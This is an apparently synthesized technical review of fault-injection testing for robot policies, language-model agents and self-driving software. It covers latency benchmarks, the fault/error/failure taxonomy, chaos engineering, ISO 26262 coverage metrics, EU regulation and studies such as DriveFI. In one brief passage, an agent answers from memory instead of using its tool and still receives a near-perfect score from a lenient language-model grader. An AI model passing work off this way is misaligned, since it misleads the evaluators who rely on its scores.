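# Stress-testing learned robot and agent policies with injected faults, delays and scarce resources

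## How faults are injected and what makes a good test condition

Fault injection means deliberately introducing faults into a system to see how it responds. Engineers first used it on computer hardware, then on software and large internet services. Researchers now apply it to robots controlled by neural networks and to software agents that run on language models. Most evaluations of these robots and agents still assume good conditions, with a working camera, a model that responds instantly and outside services that return correct results.

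A small departure from those conditions can greatly reduce performance. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated robot arm that picks up a bowl and sets it down on a plate moving at 10 centimetres per second. The arm succeeded in 71.5 percent of runs when the neural network's answer arrived without delay, and in 40.5 percent when the answer took a tenth of a second. On another of the several tasks tested, the same delay lowered the success rate only from 86.5 to 74.0 percent. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) gave software agents 25 tasks that called for outside tools, first with working tools and then with tools that failed in ways taken from incident reports. The average score for task completion fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of ten.

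Could conditions like these become standard, so that anyone who reports a success rate also reports it under delay and with failing tools? Which failures would such tests still miss?

### Two loops and where they break

A policy is the learned part of a system that maps what the system observes to what it does next. For the arm with the bowl, the policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In the simplest arrangement, the robot sends an image to the model, stands still until the output arrives, carries out a short series of movements and sends the next image. The time between sending the observation and receiving the actions is the inference latency. The plate keeps moving during that time, so a delay that would only slow the robot in a motionless scene can make it miss.

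A language-model agent repeats the same cycle in text. It observes the user's request and the results of its earlier steps, and the model computes a response. The response may contain an action, which is a call to a tool such as a search service or a booking system. The result of the call becomes part of the model's next input. The agent stack is the software around the model that carries out the calls, handles errors and determines when the agent stops. Many stacks connect to tools through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

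Differences between stacks matter when something breaks. One of the three stacks that Iannillo and colleagues compared asks the model in every round for a new plan and a yes-or-no decision on whether to continue. The other two stop as soon as the model writes a message without a tool call. After a tool failed, the planning stack called a different tool in 68 percent of cases, while the other two made no further call in 44 and 49 percent of cases and finished with whatever answer they had.

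A perturbation can enter at any point of either loop. A camera can deliver a frozen image, and radiation can flip a bit in the model's stored weights. A second program on the same processor can leave the model too little time to compute. This is a form of resource starvation, in which a system gets less processor time, memory, bandwidth, tokens or tool calls than it needs. The network between a robot and a remote computer can delay data, and a motor can turn less than commanded. A tool can return an error or a wrong number. When several agents work together, messages between them can arrive late or incomplete.

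No single injector reaches all of these places. Iannillo and colleagues' injector sits between the agent and its tools, so it needs no change to either, but it cannot produce a fault inside the model. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) intercept messages between agents without injecting faults into the model's own reasoning. A good result with either injector is therefore evidence of robustness only to faults in the part of the loop that the injector reaches.

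### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between fault, error and failure, which everyday language uses almost interchangeably. Most later work on fault injection follows its usage. A failure is an event in which a system's service, as a user or another component can observe it, departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, or what investigators judge to be the cause.

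Suppose a currency service contains a bug. The bug is a fault, and it may lie dormant for years. One day it puts a wrong exchange rate into the service's memory (an error), and the service sends that rate to a travel-booking agent (a failure of the service). For the agent, the wrong rate is an external fault. It puts a wrong number in the agent's working text (another error), and the agent books a hotel the customer cannot afford.

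Because of this chaining, an injector doesn't need real bugs. It imitates one component's failure at the interface, and that failure is the next component's fault. The chaining also explains why a fault may do no harm. The agent may never use the exchange rate, or may overwrite it with a better figure from elsewhere, and the error then disappears before anyone outside could notice.

Avižienis and colleagues classify failures by what is wrong with the output. In a content failure the information itself is wrong. In a timing failure it comes too early or too late, and a complete halt combines the two. They also ask whether the system signals the problem, and for learned policies this may be the more important distinction. A visible fault announces itself, for example with an error message; a silent fault yields a plausible but wrong result and no message. (The vocabulary is a trap here. In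 the taxonomy of 2004 a "silent failure" means no output at all, while a plausible wrong answer counts as an "unsignaled" failure. Much of the writing on agents has moved the word "silent" to the second case.)

Faults also need to be classified by duration. Iannillo and colleagues call a failure permanent if it recurs on every call until somebody repairs the cause, transient if it passes quickly on its own, and intermittent if good and bad behaviour alternate in bursts. Avižienis and colleagues instead use "intermittent" for a group that combines transient physical faults with software bugs that are hard to reproduce. Retrying overcomes a transient fault but wastes effort on a permanent one, so a test that contains only transient faults will make any stack with a retry loop look more robust than it is.

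### From processors to Netflix

Engineers inject faults because many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to study in a live system, as Zhou and colleagues note in their history of the method. Early tools imitated hardware faults by altering the state of processors and memory. Later tools injected faults into distributed software, and network emulators such as NetEm could delay, drop or duplicate real traffic.

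*Assessing Dependability with Software Fault Injection* (Natella, Cotroneo and Madeira, 2016) describes software fault injection as deliberately putting software faults into a system to anticipate the worst that faulty software can cause. The survey traces how the techniques became more representative of real faults, more efficient and easier to use. Representative faults are especially hard to create in software because a tester can change a program in endless ways, and few of those changes resemble the mistakes that programmers make.

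The best-known descendant is Netflix's Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines in the live service. It runs only during working hours, so that engineers are available if something goes wrong. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) turned the practice into a method with four principles: state a hypothesis about the system's steady state, vary events that occur in the real world, experiment in production, and automate the experiments to run continuously. To explain why testing should go beyond normal operation, the paper cites a study that traced 92 percent of catastrophic system failures to incorrect handling of non-fatal errors.

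The steady state is a measurable output that stays regular when the system works. Netflix chose the number of users who start a video each second. To test whether the service works without its bookmark function, which remembers where a viewer left off, engineers would split a small percentage of users into two groups. In one group every request to the bookmark service fails, and in the other nothing changes. The hypothesis is that both groups start videos at about the same rate, and the engineers try to disprove it. Finer measurements such as processor load serve as warnings, but the hypothesis concerns only what users can notice.

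*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) applied the approach to language-model agents by injecting timeouts, rate limits and incomplete responses. Parts of the Netflix method transfer easily, certainly including automation, because a developer who replaces a model's weights has reason to distrust earlier results, much as Netflix's engineers did after changing their code. Experiments in production are harder to defend when the system is a robot arm near people. Even in ordinary software, practitioners seem to write less about production experiments than the principle's prominence would suggest. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of chaos engineering in practice, found steady states and hypotheses among the most frequent concepts and production experiments in fewer sources.

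### The same task, clean and perturbed

A failed run under an injected fault doesn't on its own show that the fault caused the failure, since the policy might have failed anyway. Netflix handles this by comparing large groups of users. Policy tests usually compare pairs of runs with the same task, starting state and random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). One run has the fault, and the other, called the clean run, does not.

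Fault-free runs should pass through the injector too. Iannillo and colleagues tested three conditions: no injector, an injector that passed everything on unchanged, and an active injector. They measured the damage from faults by comparing the last two. Otherwise they would have attributed the injector's own delay, roughly 0.1 to 0.5 seconds per tool call, to the faults. Comparing the two fault-free conditions also gives a rough measure of noise. On completed runs, they differed by 0.17 points for one model and 0.26 for the other on a ten-point scale, while faults lowered scores by 4.85 points. That much noise is normal, because two runs of a language-model agent can differ even with the same seed, and after the first fault the agent may call different tools altogether.

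The usual summary is the robustness ratio, the success rate under faults divided by the clean success rate. For the bowl and the plate, it is 40.5/71.5, or 0.57. The ratio is useful for comparing how sensitive policies are to faults, but it is misleading when used to choose between policies.

The ratio of a policy's success rate under a fault to its success rate without one has to appear next to both rates, because a policy that completes fewer tasks can have the better ratio. Suppose policy A completes 90 percent of tasks without the fault and 60 percent with it, while policy B completes 60 percent and 45 percent. A completes more tasks in both conditions, so it is the better choice however often the fault occurs, unless its failures do more damage than B's. Yet B has the better ratio, 0.75 against 0.67, and loses fewer percentage points. A policy that succeeds in only 2 percent of runs,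 with or without the fault, would have a perfect ratio of 1.

Pairs also show how many tasks changed in each direction, which the two rates don't. In 100 tasks, A's fall from 90 to 60 could mean that the fault broke 30 tasks, or that A lost 35 and gained 5 others by luck. The standard error of the 30-point drop is 4.6 points in the first case and 5.6 in the second, against 5.7 for two unrelated sets of runs. So pairing adds little precision when luck has a large effect on the results, but it still gives engineers a list of the tasks that went wrong, which they can inspect one by one.

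### What a standard condition has to satisfy

Database researchers had faced most of these problems by 2003, when Vieira and Madeira published *A Dependability Benchmark for OLTP Application Environments*. Their benchmark adds a "faultload", a prescribed set of faults and stressful conditions, to an established speed test for transaction databases. It first measures the system without faults and then injects one fault at a time. Before each injection, the tester restores the system so that damage does not accumulate, then lets it reach its normal working speed. Their requirements, with some additions for learned policies, give six criteria for judging a test condition.

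A good test condition should be realistic. Avižienis and colleagues explain that protection against faults rests on an assumption about which faults will occur, and gives no assurance against others. If a tester invents the fault profile (the list of faults with their probabilities, durations and places of entry), the test covers only that invented profile. Better data are scarce. Kanoun, Koopman and colleagues (2008) point out in *Dependability Benchmarking* that the organisations with the best records of what went wrong have competitive reasons to keep them private.

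Repeatability, the second criterion, can only be statistical for most language-model agents. Vieira and Madeira already accepted statistical repeatability for databases. A tester can still fix the starting state, the seed and the rule that triggers faults.

The third is a known dose, the number of injected faults that a run meets. Papers do not always report this number, although it can change the result. In 55 of the 450 runs that Iannillo and colleagues made with the injector active, no fault fired. Excluding those runs raises the measured loss in task completion from 60 to 67 percent. Under the same fault profile, the planning stack met 8.6 faults per run and another stack met 1.8 because the first made more tool calls, so the difference between their results reflects exposure to faults as well as skill. Zhou and colleagues check each fault after scheduling it and count it only if it reached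 the message it was supposed to alter.

A condition should also leave the task solvable. Gupta defines a fault by its probability, its effect on the tool's response and whether a retry can succeed. A retry can succeed after a timeout but not after an account suspension. If the agent has no other way to complete the task after a suspension, it should stop and tell the user, but a test that counts only completed tasks would score this as zero, the same as a blunder.

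A good test condition must also separate good policies from bad ones, which it can't do if nearly all of them fail or nearly all succeed. For this reason, Wen and colleagues admitted only policies with high success in motionless scenes at zero latency, and rejected several popular benchmarks. On one of those benchmarks, a leading VLA averaged 16.9 percent success without any added delay. Small samples also make it hard to tell policies apart. Gupta ran 20 tasks twice in each setting, so one episode changes a setting's success rate by 2.5 points. That equals the reported gap between his two agent designs, which lost 7.5 and 10 percent under faults. His conclusion that the simpler design copes better with faults may be right, but it needs more runs to support it.

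The last criterion, a score that measures what matters, is easy to get wrong. Vieira and Madeira report availability from both the database's side and the users' side, because a database that answers a single terminal counts as available by the first measure while every other user waits. For agents, Gupta checks the final state of the system, such as whether a confirmed booking exists for the right passenger, and ignores how the agent describes it. Iannillo and colleagues used a language model to grade answers, and its grading was more lenient. One agent received 9.8 out of ten for fulfilling the task even though it converted all its units from memory instead of using the tool.

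An agent can also complete its task unsafely. Google's *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026), a slide deck by one of the company's engineers, describes experiments for a banking agent. One adds a five-second delay to every call to the bank. Another tests whether the agent immediately buys a $2,000 laptop when a customer says he will buy it if he saves $500 this month. Every component works in the second case, so injecting random component failures would be a poor way to find the error.

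Even a condition that met all six criteria would become a standard only once developers and buyers agreed to use it. Kanoun and colleagues say this agreement distinguishes a benchmark from other tests, and in 2008 they knew of no dependability benchmark that had it. They also expected validation to be slow, because a buyer can check a claim about speed within days but may need months or years of operation to learn whether a reliable system handles real faults as the benchmark predicted. *How to Specify Dependability Benchmarks for OLTP Application Environments* (2004) had already criticized designers of dependability benchmarks for neglecting validation, which risks wrong conclusions about which system is better.

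## Fault injection in safety standards and official guidance

The car industry has agreed on a safety standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, which includes fault injection among its test methods. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition in 2011. The standard lists the work that developers have to do and document before they can claim that a component is safe enough for its purpose. Unlike a benchmark, it doesn't rank products.

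The amount of work depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A (lowest risk) to D (highest). Developers set the level by judging how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in situations where a failure would be dangerous, and how well a driver could still keep control.

ISO 26262 recommends fault injection at several stages. For a software unit, which may be a single function, it recommends the method at ASIL A to C and highly recommends it at ASIL D, according to Hitex's *Fault Injection and Robustness Testing* (2018). For software integration, where the units run together, the 2018 edition highly recommends it from ASIL C upward, according to the test-tool vendor Parasoft. *Accelerating Transient Fault Injection Campaigns by using Dynamic HDL Slicing* (2020) gives the same grade for the development of integrated circuits. "Highly recommended" is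 the strongest grade in the standard's tables, and *Orchestrating an ISO26262 Fault Campaign*, from Siemens, which sells software for such campaigns, treats the method as mandatory for the higher levels.

At the unit level, a tester might corrupt a variable, a line of code or a processor register, which are examples that Embitel's *Fault injection testing of safety critical automotive software* takes from the standard. The tester then checks whether the system detects the fault and reaches its safe state, a condition in which it can do no harm. An emergency-braking assistant might do this by switching itself off and lighting a warning lamp.

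The standard's tables also include a resource usage test, which Parasoft lists as highly recommended at every level for integration. The test checks that the software has enough processor time and memory, so a developer could pass it without learning what the software does when these run short.

### Putting a number on a safeguard

For chips, engineers use fault injection to estimate diagnostic coverage, which is the share of dangerous faults that a safeguard catches, with each fault weighted by how often it occurs. They inject faults into a simulation of the chip and count how many the safeguard catches.

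Engineers measuring a safeguard's coverage have to be careful about which faults they count. *Efficient Fault Injection based on Dynamic HDL Slicing Technique* (2020) calls a fault critical if it makes the system fail when no safeguard is present, and proposes injecting only critical faults. Suppose engineers flip 1,000 register bits. With the safeguard off, 400 flips cause a failure and 600 do nothing because the program overwrites the value or never reads it. With the safeguard on, it prevents 380 of the 400 failures. If all flips are equally likely, coverage is 380/400, or 95 percent. An engineer who counted all 1,000 flips would report 98 percent, and could push the figure even higher by choosing more flips that do nothing. Tests of agents have the same problem when the agent never uses the result that the injector corrupted.

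ISO 26262 then combines the coverage of all parts into the single-point fault metric. A single-point fault is a dangerous fault in a part with no safeguard, and a residual fault is one that slips past the safeguard its part does have. The metric is

$$\text{SPFM} = 1 - \frac{\sum (\lambda_{\text{single-point}} + \lambda_{\text{residual}})}{\sum \lambda}$$

where λ is a failure rate, usually in FIT (failures per billion hours of operation), and the lower sum runs over all safety-related parts. Here is a braking controller with invented rates, in which every fault would be dangerous if nothing caught it:

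| Part | Failure rate (FIT) | Share caught | Rate left over (FIT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor core | 60 | 99% | 0.6 |
| Memory | 30 | 99% | 0.3 |
| Clock circuit | 10 | no safeguard | 10.0 |
| Total | 100 | | 10.9 |

The metric is 1 − 10.9/100, or 89.1 percent. The standard's targets are 90 percent for ASIL B, 97 for C and 99 for D, so this controller misses all three. A monitor that catches 90 percent of clock faults cuts their contribution from 10 FIT to 1 and raises the metric to 98.1 percent, enough for C. For D, the monitor would have to catch 99 percent. Improving the processor's safeguard from 99 to 99.9 percent instead would raise the metric by only about half a percentage point, so engineers can also use the calculation to decide where to spend money.

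### Why the calculation works for chips

A two-input logic gate has three places to inject a fault, as SemiWiki explains, and a modern chip can have more than a million gates. If each place can stick at zero or one, such a chip has at least six million possible permanent faults, not counting transient ones. Engineers don't simulate them all; a gate-level campaign typically runs hundreds of thousands of simulations, according to *RESCUE* (2019). But because the list of faults is finite, engineers can draw a random sample from it and state a margin of error. If a safeguard catches 990 of 1,000 randomly drawn critical faults, the share of all critical faults it catches is probably within about 0.6 percentage points of 99 percent.

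Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues (2026), in *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems*, list fault-injection campaigns among the largest costs of certification. They propose using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which fault to inject next, but they haven't tested the idea. Faults chosen for what they reveal would not be a random sample, so the share detected would need correcting before it could be used to estimate coverage.

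Chips meet two further conditions. Component tests and records from the field supply failure rates, and the developer can usually name a safe state.

Even ordinary software fails the second of the three conditions. Bugs don't appear at random over time, as transistor failures from wear do, so they have no failure rate to put into the formula. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) reviews the 2011 edition's software requirements one by one. It describes the standard as relying on sufficiently rigorous development to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. A learned policy is software, so it falls under the part of the standard that never had a coverage figure.

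### How much carries over to a learned policy

How well the reasoning behind fault injection in chips applies to neural networks depends on where the fault enters. Salay and Czarnecki consider fault injection applicable to neural networks, for instance by randomly altering the trained weights. If the alteration imitates a flipped bit in memory, the reasoning for chips applies almost unchanged. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits that can flip, but engineers can still sample from them.

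The possible faults at a policy's inputs cannot all be listed. An engineer can list camera faults, such as a black, frozen or delayed image, and may be able to find out how often each occurs. But a faulty currency tool can return any wrong number as the exchange rate, and a faulty text tool can return any plausible sentence. Incident reports supply some frequencies, though they underrepresent silent faults, which people are less likely to notice and report.

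Faults in training are even harder to inject. Salay and Czarnecki's examples include a camera mounted at a different angle during data collection than on the vehicle, a city whose appearance slowly changes, and a training objective that gives too little weight to safety. An injector can't switch these faults on and off in a finished network, and how often they cause a failure depends on what the vehicle encounters on the road.

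The safe state is also less obvious. A driver-assistance system can switch off and hand control to the driver, but a driverless car can't do that at motorway speed, so Andreasyan and colleagues list fail-operational behaviour (continuing to work after a fault) among the requirements for autonomous driving. A robot arm may freeze while holding a hot pan over somebody's hand, and an agent may stop after paying for a flight but before booking the hotel. Developers can define a safe state for these cases, but only task by task, and sometimes moment by moment.

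ISO 26262 also assumes a complete specification of correct behaviour, which nobody can write for recognising a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki calculated what share of the standard's verification and testing methods remains usable without a specification or an interpretable model, giving double weight to highly recommended methods. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain, even if engineers can interpret the model's inner workings. With a specification but a model that nobody can interpret, 97 percent of the testing methods remain, but only 26 percent of the verification methods. The lack of a specification therefore reduces the share of usable testing methods far more than the lack of interpretability does. It also directly affects fault injection, because a tester who doesn't know the correct output can't always tell whether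 a fault led to a wrong one.

Their remedy is a partial specification, which includes rules such as that a pedestrian must be less than 8 feet tall. A monitor can check the network's output against these rules while the vehicle drives and trigger the safe state if the output breaks one. Engineers could measure the monitor's coverage much as they do for a chip, by corrupting the network's outputs and counting how many of the dangerous ones the monitor stops. I would trust that figure only for the kinds of corruption they injected, because the network's own mistakes may look quite different.

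### Hazards with nothing broken

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise when every part works as designed. A camera image frozen by a broken chip falls under ISO 26262, but a network that misses a pedestrian against a low sun while the camera is working falls under ISO 21448. Salay and Czarnecki, who wrote while ISO 21448 was still in development, say it uses known classes of limitations as triggers in test scenarios. They found no requirements in it for the software development itself.

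Delay falls under both standards. A policy may respond late because a processor is failing, or because the network was always too slow for the traffic around it, in which case nothing has malfunctioned. An injected delay imitates both cases, so it is a useful test condition for either standard.

UL 4600 is a standard for vehicles that drive with no human ready to take over. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Concas, Nurminen and colleagues, 2020) describes it as technology-neutral and focused on safety principles, but limited by its lack of benchmarks for road tests and criteria for safety or performance. Developers therefore have to set their own pass criteria. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, addresses the safety of AI in road vehicles and builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

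### What European law asks for

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products and AI for listed sensitive uses, such as biometric identification. A travel-booking agent would not normally fall into either category.

The European Commission's text of *Article 15*, which predates the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act, requires providers to make high-risk systems "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. It mentions technical redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to do this. The article does not prescribe a particular fault test or specify fault types, rates, durations or a pass mark. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

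The technical standards that were supposed to supply the detail are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites this delay as one reason for postponing the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The same regulation removes machinery, including robots that count as machinery, from the products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that no harmonised standards on AI are available under the Machinery Regulation yet, although its general health and safety requirements remain in force. Manufacturers of robot arms therefore know roughly when the new requirements will apply, but not which faults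 their robots will have to withstand.

### One vendor's advice for agents

Among these documents, the most concrete guidance for language-model agents comes from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), which publishes recommendations for building agents called the Agentic AI Lens. *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* advises teams to run fault-injection experiments at least once a month and to add load tests under constrained resources. Before each experiment, the team should write down which fallback it expects to activate, how much loss of capability is acceptable and how long recovery may take. AWS also recommends that operations staff deliberately cause failures in a realistic environment every quarter and practise responding to them. Unlike Netflix, AWS advises against running the experiments in production.

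A companion page, AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components*, sorts the failures to test by type. Broken tools and slow models are the easiest to inject. Lost messages and deadlocks between agents are harder because they arise from several parts interacting. AWS considers disruptions of the business process the most often missed, such as when another team changes the format of a form or an approval comes late. In these cases, every service responds and monitoring shows nothing wrong, but the agent delivers a wrong or incomplete result. AWS also recommends turning known failure patterns, including those from production incidents, into permanent tests.

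This advice from AWS is sensible, though AWS also sells a tool for following it, AWS Fault Injection Service. The advice sets a schedule but doesn't specify a fault profile, dose or number of runs, so two teams could both follow it and get results that can't be compared. ISO 26262 and Article 15 don't specify these conditions for agents either.

The lack of a specified number of runs matters most for AWS's advice to block a release if the new version handles failures worse than the old one. An agent that copes with a fault in 90 percent of runs will fail a single test one time in ten, even if nothing has changed. If a new version copes in only 80 percent of runs, a team needs about 200 runs of each version for each fault to detect the drop four times out of five at the usual 5 percent significance level.

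## Random and searched-for faults in driving and embodied systems

Testers learn little from two hundred runs with a fault if the fault always occurs when it can do no harm. A driving system processes several camera images a second, and a fault during any of them could corrupt dozens of variables, but on an empty road almost none of those faults matter. Testers can choose faults at random or use what they know about the vehicle to search for dangerous ones. Researchers have tried both methods since 2018, with very different results.

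### Early tests in simulated traffic

Early fault studies of self-driving cars mostly examined single components, such as the neural network that recognises objects. In *AVFI*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) described a tool, first presented in 2018, for testing the whole chain from sensor to steering. They connected it to CARLA, an open-source simulator of city traffic. The simulated car had one forward-facing camera. A single neural network, trained to imitate recorded driving, turned the camera's images into control commands.

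AVFI can alter the camera image, flip bits in hardware, delay or drop the network's output, and add noise to the network's weights. It measures how many trips the car completes within a fixed time and how many traffic violations it commits per kilometre, including crossing lanes, driving on the kerb and hitting something. It also records the time between a fault and the first violation, which is the time that would be available for a safeguard to act.

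With faulty camera images, the car completed fewer trips and committed more violations per kilometre, and both measures varied more than in clean runs. Violations also rose significantly when the injector delayed the network's output to the steering and pedals. A delay of 30 frames lasted two seconds, because the simulator ran at 15 frames per second. The paper calls this "a mere 2 s", but a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in that time, and a human driver with the same delay would crash too. These were preliminary results for one network, and they show how to measure robustness more than how robust driving systems are.

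### Predicting which fault will matter

The same group then worked with the chip maker NVIDIA on a tool called DriveFI, which predicts where a fault would be dangerous before simulating it. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, start from a safety margin:

$$\delta = d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{stop}}$$

Here $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, and $d_{\text{stop}}$ is the distance it needs to stop with the hardest comfortable braking. The car counts as safe while the margin δ is positive both ahead and to the sides. A fault is critical if δ is positive without the fault and zero or negative with it.

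In one example, a car is travelling on a motorway at 33.5 metres per second (about 120 km/h) and accelerating when another driver changes lanes in front of it, cutting the margin from 20 metres to 2. At that moment the injector raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car can no longer brake in time. A little earlier, the same fault would have occurred while the margin was still 20 metres.

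DriveFI finds such moments in four steps:

1. It runs each driving scenario without faults and records the software's main variables at every camera frame.
2. It trains a Bayesian network, a model of how likely each variable's values are given the values of the variables that influence it. The network follows the flow of data through the driving software and covers three successive time steps. The training data include runs with random faults, because some variables hardly change in normal driving.
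3. For every frame and every type of fault, it sets the affected variable to its corrupted value in the model and computes the car's most likely speed, heading and steering angle one step later. It also cuts the variable off from its usual causes. Otherwise the model might conclude from a wide-open throttle that the road ahead must be clear. The predicted state gives a new stopping distance, and therefore a new margin.
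4. It simulates in full only those faults for which the predicted margin is gone.

The researchers applied the search to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in three urban scenarios of 2,400 frames each. They used 41 fault types, each of which corrupts one output for one frame, for example by setting the brake to zero or deleting an obstacle. That makes 98,400 possible faults per scenario, and simulating one scenario's faults would have taken 615 days. DriveFI picked out 561 critical faults across the three scenarios in less than four hours, and simulating those took about another 54 hours.

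Of the 561 faults, 460 (82 percent) produced a hazard, meaning that the car came within a metre of an obstacle or strayed 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane. They were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 frames. Typical cases were deleting a pedestrian in the frame where the software first registered one, and adding a burst of acceleration in the frame where the car began to brake. Losing the lane markings became critical in a turn with no car ahead to follow. One scenario, in which all other traffic kept to a different lane, contained no critical faults.

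Random fault injection produced no hazard in 5,000 runs over several weeks. The software computes new commands many times per second, so the next command soon replaces a wrong one. It also combines several sensors, tracks objects over time and smooths its commands. Even when the injector corrupted the throttle for 30 frames in a row, a car running NVIDIA's software compensated by braking afterwards. In a similar run with Apollo, the car had too little room left to compensate.

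However, the comparison between 561 and zero isn't quite fair, because the random runs included 2,400 that flipped bits in the calculations of a graphics processor running NVIDIA's driving software, and the guided search never ran on that software. Most of those flips had no effect on the car's commands. About 7 percent made the software crash or hang, a visible fault that a backup system could handle, and 1.9 percent silently changed the commands.

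The list of possible faults gives a better comparison. At least 460 of the 295,200 faults in the three Apollo scenarios are hazardous, or about one in 640. If all 5,000 random runs had drawn from that list, they should have hit about eight hazardous faults. Each simulated run chosen by DriveFI was still about 500 times as likely as a random draw to reveal a hazard.

DriveFI simulated the faults that its model predicted would be critical, which shows how often those predictions were right. Estimating how many critical faults the model missed would also have required simulating a large random sample of the faults it rejected.

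### When guided faults did only slightly better

*Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh, 2018) found a much smaller advantage in tests of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance. The researchers used a hazard analysis to identify when a wrong command would be dangerous. For example, accelerating is dangerous when the car is less than two to three seconds behind the vehicle ahead and closing in. The injector waited for such a condition and then corrupted data from the radar, the camera or the car's own sensors. For comparison, the researchers injected the same faults at random times.

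| | Guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Faults scheduled | 5,640 | 5,640 |
| Faults that took effect | 3,678 | 5,640 |
| Faults that led to a hazard | 1,316 | 1,634 |
| Hazards per fault that took effect | 35.8% | 29.0% |
| Hazards per scheduled fault | 23.3% | 29.0% |
| Share of hazards without an alert to the driver | 30.5% | 53.7% |

Rubaiyat and colleagues compare guided and random injection by the number of hazards per fault that took effect. They conclude that guided injection covers hazards better, though they want larger experiments to confirm it. In about a third of the guided runs, the dangerous condition never arose, so the injector injected no fault. When those runs are included, random injection caused more hazards for the same number of runs.

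Neither comparison isolates the effect of good timing, because the random faults lasted until the end of the run and the guided ones lasted only as long as the dangerous condition. Which method caused more hazards also depended on the fault. Simulated rain on the camera image led to a hazard in 93 percent of guided cases and 68 percent of random ones, while random noise in the radar data did so in 36 and 54 percent. The researchers had replaced openpilot's own vision software, which was not open source, with a small lane detector of their own, so the rain result is little evidence of how the original software would perform.

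The long duration probably explains much of why random faults so often caused hazards here and never did in the DriveFI experiments. When a wrong distance persists for the rest of the drive, the software has no correct value to help it recover. A report of "random faults" should therefore also include the rest of the fault profile, such as how long the faults last.

### Errors in what the car perceives

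More recent work injects the mistakes that a perception system might make, regardless of cause. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) places an injector between a simulated car's perception and its control software. The car had to cross a one-way street without traffic lights while five vehicles with right of way approached at up to 54 km/h. The researchers ran the crossing 8,695 times without injected errors and 9,661 times with the injector on.

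The injector roughly tripled the odds of a collision, from a baseline of about one in a hundred. The average closest distance to another vehicle fell from 8.6 to 7.0 metres. The type of error made a large difference:

| Injected error | Odds of a collision relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| A real vehicle goes undetected | 5.20 |
| Part of the field of view is blocked | 4.92 |
| Vehicles appear at the wrong angle | 2.52 |
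| A vehicle appears that does not exist | 2.23 |
| Perception lags by about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds | 1.81 |
| Vehicles appear at the wrong distance | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

These ratios probably understate the harm, because many runs with the injector on had no error. In half of the test conditions, the program chose at random at the start of each run whether the error would be present throughout, with a 1 to 50 percent chance that it would be. About four in ten of all runs with the injector on would therefore have been error-free.

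The car's controller was also a simple set of rules for finding gaps in the traffic, and the perception system was a stand-in that added noise to the simulator's true positions. Nascimento and colleagues chose this design so that they could trace an error to its consequence. Their experiment shows how much harm a given mistake causes with this controller at this intersection, but not how often a neural network would make the mistake or how a learned policy would react to it.

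### Tests written by a language model

*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, October 2026) uses a language model to write fault tests. A tester specifies the fault, its severity and when it starts, and the model rewrites the program of an existing driving scenario to include it. The driving software then runs on a real embedded computer connected to a simulated road, an arrangement called hardware-in-the-loop testing. This can reveal timing problems and processor faults that a pure simulation would miss.

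The researchers fine-tuned the model on 600 combinations of scenario and fault and tested it on 200 others. For driving software with separate perception, planning and control modules, about 89 percent of the generated tests compiled and ran to the end, compared with 55 percent of those written by a language model without this training.

The driving tasks also ranked much the same in the generated tests as in the handwritten ones. When the injector dropped 10 percent of camera frames, the car completed 94 percent of vehicle-following runs in the handwritten tests and 92 percent in the generated ones. Overtaking was far more sensitive. The car completed 55 percent of overtaking runs in the handwritten tests and 62 percent in the generated ones, down from at least 94 percent in both when only 1 percent of frames were missing. A robustness figure averaged over tasks would hide this difference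 between following and overtaking.

Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that their tool cuts the preparation of each fault type from 12 hours to 10 minutes. For a campaign of 1,000 runs and 20 fault types, however, the total falls only from 440 hours to 203, because the runs still take 200. DriveFI shortens that part by reducing the number of runs. FaultGene also doesn't search for the worst moment to inject a fault. During its training, the developers rejected tests in which the fault had no noticeable effect on safety, so the failure rates in these tests are not estimates of the failure rate on the road.

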